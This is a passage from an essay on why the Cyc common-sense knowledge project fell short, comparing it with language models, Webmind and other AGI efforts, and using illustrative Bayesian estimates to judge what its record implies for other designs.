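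Many years later, former employees wrote in an online discussion that programmers with a deadline sometimes built an algorithm by hand to produce an answer that Lenat expected Cyc to derive from its general knowledge. Nobody has confirmed these anonymous accounts. If they are accurate, some of Cyc's successes came from ordinary programming and are weak evidence that its representation worked.

### Programs that learned from text

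Lenat (1995) wrote that word statistics could not resolve the ambiguities that people resolve with common sense. In one of his examples, Mary pours water into a kettle and, when it whistles, pours the water into her cup. Japanese has different words for cold and hot water, but the English sentence doesn't mention temperature, so a translator has to know that kettles heat water to choose the right words.

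This was a reasonable view of the statistical programs of 1995, but it did not hold for later ones. A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting missing or following words, and training slightly adjusts its connections after each prediction. If information about kettles helps with the predictions, training can build it into the connections without anyone entering an assertion about kettles.

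Machine translation showed the strength of learning before chatbots did. The software company ABBYY spent more than $80 million on a system that translated each sentence into a common representation of meaning, and from there into the other language. By the early 2010s the company had realised that it could not compete with Google's statistical translator. Lenat had intended CycL to serve as such a representation, and he thought that good translation required common sense. So a program that learned to translate well must have acquired some common sense, or translation must require less of it than he believed.

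Cyc itself made slower progress with English. In 1994 Guha and Lenat reported that its grammar program could handle about 75% of the sentences in the news stories of a typical issue of USA Today. They said Cyc could work out the meaning of most of those sentences if it knew all the names. In 2006 Cycorp reported that a newer method, which combined grammar, statistics and checks against Cyc's knowledge, produced correct CycL sentences only about half the time. The two figures measure different things, but together they do not suggest that Cyc was about to start learning by reading.

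Sentences like the one about the police and the demonstrators became a standard test of common sense. Davis and two colleagues proposed the test in 2012 as the Winograd Schema Challenge. Each item has two versions that differ by a word or two, which changes who a pronoun refers to. In March 2020, Lenat drew attention to research in which language models such as GPT-2 and BERT still did poorly on a larger collection of these sentences. Later models handled such sentences routinely.

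High scores on these tests are hard to interpret. The sentence about the demonstrators has been in print for decades, so a model's training data may include it along with the answer. Each item also offers only two choices, so a program that can solve 80% of the items and guesses the rest will score about 90%. Giving credit only when a program gets both versions of an item right is stricter, since a program that always chooses the first person mentioned then scores zero instead of 50%. Even so, word associations can sometimes give the answer away.

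Davis raised a more general problem, which is that nobody has a representative sample of common-sense inferences. A model can do well at resolving pronouns and badly at, say, predicting where things end up when somebody tips a tray. A test score therefore shows only how well a model does on the kind of question in the test. Better evidence of common sense is that people can make up a new question and often get a sensible answer from the model. Around 2000, no program could answer such questions sensibly over a wide range of everyday subjects.

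### What learned models change

The success of language models refutes Lenat's claim that people had to write down common sense before a program could learn from text, but not his view that intelligent behaviour requires a great deal of knowledge. Language models train on far more text than any person could read, and much of what they can do depends on information learned from it.

The skeptics were right that explicit facts and deduction were not the only way to give a computer common sense. Dreyfus had seen more promise in neural networks than in Cyc. But he also thought everyday understanding depended on having a body, and a model trained only on text lacks one, as Cyc did.

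The builders have a similar difficulty with grounding. Their best argument was the one about replacing Cyc's names with codes, but a language model starts with only codes. It receives each word, or part of a word, as an arbitrary number, and before training nothing connects the number for "ball" with roundness or rolling. After training, the model can still answer new questions about balls, and it would learn just as well if engineers had shuffled the numbers beforehand.

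The renaming argument shows that a program doesn't use the English meanings of its labels, but not that relations between symbols can never be enough. Quantity may explain part of the difference between Cyc and models trained on text. Cyc had about ten assertions for each term in 2002, while a large collection of text mentions balls in a vast number of situations. The comparison with codebreaking looks more convincing now than it did in 2008, because training finds useful structure in text that nobody has explained to the model.

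Yudkowsky's followers could reply that language models are grounded indirectly, because people with senses wrote the text the models learn from. That may be true, but people with senses also wrote Cyc's assertions. His followers could also say that language models don't really understand what they produce, but then the claim about grounding would no longer predict which questions a program will get wrong, and testing its answers couldn't settle the matter.

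His criticism of named concepts joined by named links has held up better. A language model represents a word as a long list of numbers that changes with the surrounding words, so "ball" gets different numbers in a sentence about dancing than in one about sports. This is closer to the flexible patterns he wanted than to an entry in CycL. Cyc's concepts may have been too simple, as he argued, even if he was wrong that better ones had to come from the senses.

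It is still hard to say how much the representation mattered, because Cyc and language models differ in many ways. People wrote Cyc's knowledge as logical statements, while language models learn theirs from much more material and store it as connection strengths. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap.

A better test would be to keep CycL but have a program write the assertions. In 2009, researchers increased the common-sense knowledge in ResearchCyc by 30% by having simple programs propose assertions and Cyc check them. With a modern language model, someone could try to make the knowledge base a hundred times larger. If Cyc could then answer everyday questions about as well as the language model, its main problem was hand-coding. If it remained brittle, the representation would more likely be at fault. Testers would have to give Cyc's reasoners the questions in CycL, so that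 trouble understanding English did not affect the results.

### The case for explicit knowledge

Some researchers still think AI needs knowledge that people can inspect. In 2025, more than 50 of them proposed a new shared knowledge resource for AI, so interest in something like Cyc has continued since Lenat's death. Unlike an explicit knowledge base, a language model usually has no single entry that an editor can find and correct when it gets a fact wrong.

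Lenat and Marcus also argued in 2023 that language models could not reason reliably. Small errors add up over a long argument. A program that gets each step right 99% of the time will get a whole 20-step argument right about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, this falls to 36%. A deduction program makes no mistakes of this kind, because each conclusion must be true if the premises are.

But most of Cyc's premises were only true by default. If an argument relies on ten such premises and each has a 5% chance of meeting an exception, all ten will hold only about 60% of the time, however carefully the program reasons. An exception caused the mistake about the melted statue, and the same can happen to any system that uses everyday generalisations. Cyc could at least show its users which assumptions it had made, so that they could look for the exception.

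Someone can support a new knowledge resource without sharing Lenat's belief that it will one day learn by itself. Davis suggested a more modest use for Cyc, rejecting impossible readings of a text or impossible suggestions from Google Translate. He thought this would be a notable achievement even if the complete system did not beat the best available translator. Gaps in Cyc's knowledge would also do less harm in this role. With a tenth of the relevant knowledge, Cyc could hardly read a newspaper, but it might still catch some of another program's mistakes.

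## How much one project's failure says about other designs

Skeptics and builders both used Cyc's record to predict how other systems would do, but one project can give only limited support to either prediction.

### Three hypotheses and one record

People who cite Cyc's failure could be arguing against any of three hypotheses. The first is that Lenat's schedule was right. The second is that hand-coded knowledge can eventually produce general intelligence. The third and broadest is that some architecture designed by people can produce it, whether people supply the knowledge or the system learns it. By 2001 Cyc still could not learn by itself, which is strong evidence against the schedule but very weak evidence against designed architectures in general.

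Some invented probabilities illustrate the difference. Suppose someone starts with even odds that the schedule was right. If it was, there might still be a 0.2 chance that some setback would leave Cyc unable to learn by itself in 2001. If it was wrong, the chance might be 0.95. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the schedule a probability of

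0.2 / (0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 0.17

Now suppose the same person starts with even odds that some designed architecture can produce general intelligence. Even if one can, Cyc's was probably not the right one, so its failure had a probability of perhaps 0.9. If no designed architecture can, Cyc was certain to fail. The result is

0.9 / (0.9 + 1.0) ≈ 0.47

The same record therefore lowers one hypothesis from 50% to about 17%, and the other only to about 47%.

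Nobody could consistently start with even odds on all three hypotheses, because they overlap. If the schedule was right, hand-coding works, and if hand-coding works, so does at least one designed architecture. A more careful calculation uses four possibilities that exclude one another, again with invented numbers:

| Possibility | Probability before | Chance that Cyc could not learn by itself in 2001 | Probability after |
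|---|---|---|---|
| Lenat's schedule was about right | 10% | 0.2 | 2% |
| Hand-coding works but takes longer | 20% | 0.8 | 18% |
| Only some other kind of design works | 50% | 1 | 57% |
| No design works | 20% | 1 | 23% |

The probability that hand-coding can ever work falls from 30% to about 20%, but the probability that some design can work falls only from 80% to 77%.

Cyc's failure raises the probability that some other kind of design works from 50% to 57%, and the probability that no design works from 20% to 23%. The odds between the two are still five to two, because Cyc was certain to fail in both cases. People building other kinds of design needed other evidence that theirs would work.

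Cyc's longer record changes the probability that hand-coding can work more than the probability that any design can. By 2023 Cyc had taken 2,000 person-years. If that much work lowers the chance of failure to 0.02 assuming hand-coding can work on schedule, and to 0.4 assuming it can work more slowly, the probability that hand-coding can ever work falls to about 10%. The probability that some design can work is still 74%, considering only Cyc's record.

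### Why Cyc was a poor experiment

Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted AI programs to be experiments that could prove their makers wrong. But in their 1993 reply to reviewers, Guha and Lenat described Cyc as an engineering effort, not an experiment with the sole purpose of testing a hypothesis. They thought content was the bottleneck in AI and called the implementation "just scaffolding". They changed CycL or the inference engine only when the existing version could not handle some piece of knowledge. On this description, Cyc tested whether enough content would make up for an architecture that nobody had tried to perfect. The builders, who cared most about architecture, could fairly say that Cyc had not tested their approach.

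Cyc was also the work of one team with one leader. Someone who worked there for a short time recalled that when the staff botanists could not agree on how to represent something, they took it to Lenat, who drew diagrams on a whiteboard and settled the matter. This probably kept the knowledge base consistent, but it also made hundreds of person-years of work depend on the same few judgements. Ten teams, each with a tenth of the labour, would have tried different ways of representing substances and causes, and the results might have shown which choices mattered.

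Customers also influenced the work. Cycorp got its first substantial government contract in 1996 and later earned about half its revenue from government agencies and the rest from companies. In MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005), Lenat admitted that the company had to "tack with the funding winds" and that maybe half of its funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

This explains only part of the delay. Even if only half of the labour after 1995 went into Lenat's main goal, about 350 person-years had gone into it by 2002, well over the 200 or so that he and Feigenbaum had once thought would be enough.

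The lack of published information is a more serious problem. Lenat and Guha's 1990 book was the last extensive description of Cyc. Cycorp put an unfinished handbook online, but removed it and most of its other public documentation between 2014 and 2016.

As of 2015, nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained, what it could do and where it failed. Several organisations had evaluated it but kept the results private. Outsiders could not tell how much of the knowledge base was about common sense and how much was about customers' subjects, such as medical records or terrorism. Researchers who tried ResearchCyc found more than 20,000 microtheories, some of them almost empty, in a hierarchy up to 50 levels deep. Davis could not tell whether the depth was deliberate, unavoidable or careless.

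Cyc also had no agreed benchmark. People can judge a translation program by its translations, but Cyc had no particular task. Davis wrote that if he made up a set of problems for it, he would not know which were fair tests and which had nothing to do with its goals. He suggested that Cycorp choose a task itself, as IBM had done in having its program Watson play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

Davis also outlined an outside evaluation. Four or five experts would each spend several months on it over about two years, with help from a similar number of consultants and someone at Cycorp. The work might take two or three person-years, about a thousandth of the labour that went into Cyc.

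Such an evaluation would have been far more informative than another missed deadline. Suppose testers in 2001 had written a thousand everyday questions, translated them into CycL and found that Cyc could answer 400. That would have been a good reason to keep adding knowledge, even though Cyc could not yet learn by itself. If Cyc had answered only 20, the case for stopping would have been strong. The published record is consistent with either result.

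Without test results, people have mostly had to judge Cyc by its reputation. Davis thought it fair to say that AI researchers, including many who worked on representing knowledge and might have been expected to sympathise, regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure". Marcus, writing just after Lenat's death in 2023, considered it neither a success nor a failure but an experiment that "never fully gelled". He quoted Ken Forbus, a computer scientist at Northwestern University whose group had used Cyc's representations for decades. Forbus credited Cyc with first showing that symbolic methods could capture significant portions of common sense. His opinion deserves weight because he knew the system well, but long-term users are likely to view Cyc favourably, since researchers who found it useless would not have spent decades with it.

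### What makes the failure hard to excuse

Many AI projects end before anyone can tell whether the idea was good, because the money runs out or the staff leave. Cyc had more time than almost any other. For its first ten years, its managers had to report to MCC only once or twice a year. Cycorp then stayed profitable and free of debt, and its employees owned all the stock, so no outside investor could close it. Marcus compared it with two younger companies that investors had once valued in the billions. Babylon Health, a medical AI company, went bankrupt after ten years, and Argo.ai lasted six.

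A project's failure is stronger evidence against its design when the funding was patient, because a sound design had more chance to succeed. Suppose a design has a 50% chance of being sound, and an unsound design always fails. If a sound design has only a 10% chance of succeeding before the money runs out, failure lowers the probability that the design is sound to 47%. If patient funding raises that chance to 60%, failure lowers the probability to 29%. Cyc was much closer to the second case than a typical start-up is.

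Cyc's failure is also hard to blame on its staff. Lenat had won a leading award in AI research for AM before he began Cyc, and he hired philosophers and subject specialists as well as programmers. Over the years, his team gave up frames, numerical certainties and finally the general theorem prover. These changes make it less likely that Cyc failed because of one simple mistake that a more flexible team would have corrected.

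Lenat's persistence also meant that people could see what the system was like after thirty years. In 2016, he described Cyc as essentially done. That year, *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, in MIT Technology Review, reported that Cyc had spotted a possible case of insider dealing. In a good example of useful common-sense reasoning, it found from an organisational chart that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier and inferred that they must know each other.

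But according to the same article, staff supplied the knowledge Cyc needed for each customer by interviewing experts, reading the customer's documents and entering what they learned into the system. Lenat had expected Cyc to become a product and start learning by reading at the same time, but it had only become a product. This is better evidence against his plan than the missed 1995 date, because a lack of time no longer explains why Cyc couldn't learn by reading.

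### Which other projects Cyc resembles

What Cyc's failure says about another design also depends on which projects seem similar enough to compare.

Cyc can be grouped with other systems that reason with logic, some of which have succeeded. Programs can reason reliably about time. Given that Mozart was born before Beethoven and died younger, for example, a program can conclude that he also died first. Other programs reason about which quantities rise or fall together, and engineers have used this to find faults in the electrical systems of cars. In each case, researchers first worked out a good theory of a limited subject. Compared with these programs, Cyc's weakness seems to be its breadth, because it had to cover subjects for which nobody had such a theory. This comparison suggests using logic for subjects people already understand well, rather than abandoning it.

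A narrower group consists of large stores of explicit knowledge. Some of these did not depend on paid experts, so they are useful to compare with Cyc. NELL, a program that collected facts from the web, had accumulated 89 million candidate facts by January 2015 and rated about two million of them as high-confidence. It listed 9,047 amphibians but no poems. ConceptNet, which grew out of volunteers' contributions to Open Mind Common Sense, had more sensible facts but mixed up different meanings. It used "cook" for both a person and an activity, and recorded that both cooks and cakes are used for satisfying hunger. A robot that reasoned from these entries might treat a cook as food. Cheaper ways of gathering facts had their own problems, so the cost of hand-coding cannot have been the only obstacle.

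Cyc was also a large AI programme, like Japan's Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992. The Japanese government and its industrial partners built parallel computers designed to run logic programs quickly. The machines worked, but few people used them, and the project did not produce the intelligent computers promised in its early publicity. If large programmes usually promise too much and commit too early to one technology, Cyc's delay might have little to do with the way it represented knowledge. A planner could then conclude that it is better to distrust ten-year schedules and fund several approaches at once.

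The Fifth Generation project, like Cyc, relied on logic, so comparing the two can't show whether the trouble came from their size or from logic. Separating these causes would require looking at large projects that didn't use logic and small ones that did. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because the small logic programs that worked had much easier tasks.

The widest group contains every attempt to design a general intelligence, and around 2000 none had succeeded. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed as (s + 1)/(n + 2), after s successes in n attempts. With no successes, the estimate is 33% after one attempt, 8% after ten and 2% after fifty. Someone could therefore be fairly hopeful about the next project after counting only Cyc, but would expect it to fail after counting every ambitious AI program since the 1950s.

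The formula treats all attempts as alike, but the builders argued that theirs would be different. That was a reasonable objection, though most people who start such a project could make it. A low initial estimate of the chance of success seems right for any new design until it does something that earlier ones could not. The estimate should not be permanent, because one success would raise it considerably.

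Cyc needed people to supply an enormous amount of knowledge and special programs to make that knowledge usable. Its record should worry the makers of any system that shares those needs. It is a serious warning about another project to type in common sense. It is a milder one about a design like Goertzel's, which would learn its knowledge but still need methods of inference that could use it quickly. It provides almost no evidence about a system that learns from examples and does not search through explicit rules.

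### What became of the builders' projects

Webmind came closest to testing a rival design around 2000. In March 2001, the company had about 45 scientists, engineers and testers working on its AI Engine, which it had been developing since mid-1998 (Webmind, 2001). Goertzel's team expected that within one to three years it would finish a program that could hold highly intelligent conversations in English, but the company closed in April 2001.

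The immediate cause of Webmind's failure was a lack of money. Goertzel (2001), in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, admitted that bankruptcy had been a danger from the start, because the first investment was enough for only a few months. When Webmind announced that bankruptcy was extremely likely, it gave mid-2002 as the planned date for completing an AI Engine with "true human-level intelligence". Goertzel (2001), in *Webmind*, reported that the team had a comprehensive design and had written much of the code.

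If Webmind had forty-five people working from mid-1998 to March 2001, they put in about 120 person-years, though the team may have been smaller at first. That is about a quarter of Cyc's total by 2001, but slightly more than the 100 person-years Lenat reported for Cyc's first eleven years. After that much work, it would have been reasonable to ask Webmind's makers for a small demonstration of general ability, even if the complete system was unfinished.

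Some of the team carried on as the Real AI Institute because they thought they were too close to their goal to give up. They described a digital mind that would begin as a baby and learn by interacting with people. So far they had been trying it on financial and biological data, and they reported that its components had "formidable abilities". Those abilities are encouraging, but they don't confirm the builders' theory, which was about what would happen when the components worked together.

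Goertzel soon turned to specialised customers because he needed money, as Lenat had. In June, *Cognitive Bioscience* (Goertzel, 2001) invited people on a mailing list to invest in a new company that would use Webmind's technology to analyse data on genes and proteins. He and some former colleagues also designed a successor to Webmind called Novamente, and in 2008 he helped start an open-source version, OpenCog. Neither became generally intelligent. Voss's company used its technology to automate customers' telephone calls, and he later founded another company, Aigo, to sell conversational assistants. Like Cycorp, Voss found a practical use for his work but did not achieve its original aim.

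The Singularity Institute never built Yudkowsky's seed AI. He came to think that making such a system safe was the more urgent problem, and the institute turned mainly to theoretical research on that. The lack of results is no evidence for or against his design, because an unbuilt system produces no results whether its design is good or bad.

None of this supports the claim that only Cyc's representation was wrong. It would have had real support if one of the builders had used a different representation and, with similar or less labour, made a system that handled everyday questions better than Cyc. The builders can fairly answer that they had far less money and time than Lenat, but if they had too little to test their designs, they had not tested their diagnosis of Cyc either.

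Yudkowsky's and Goertzel's own forecasts also make their shortage of resources a weaker excuse. Yudkowsky had not expected a seed AI to need a project on the scale of Cyc, and Goertzel had expected a team of about 45 to finish within a few years. Goertzel then worked on related designs for two more decades, though usually with little money. His record is evidence against his early schedule, as Cyc's is against Lenat's, but it doesn't show whether a better-funded version would have worked.

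Language models eventually acquired broad knowledge without hand-coding, but they were not based on the builders' designs. They also differ from Cyc in so many ways that their success cannot show that the project's only flaw was how it represented knowledge.
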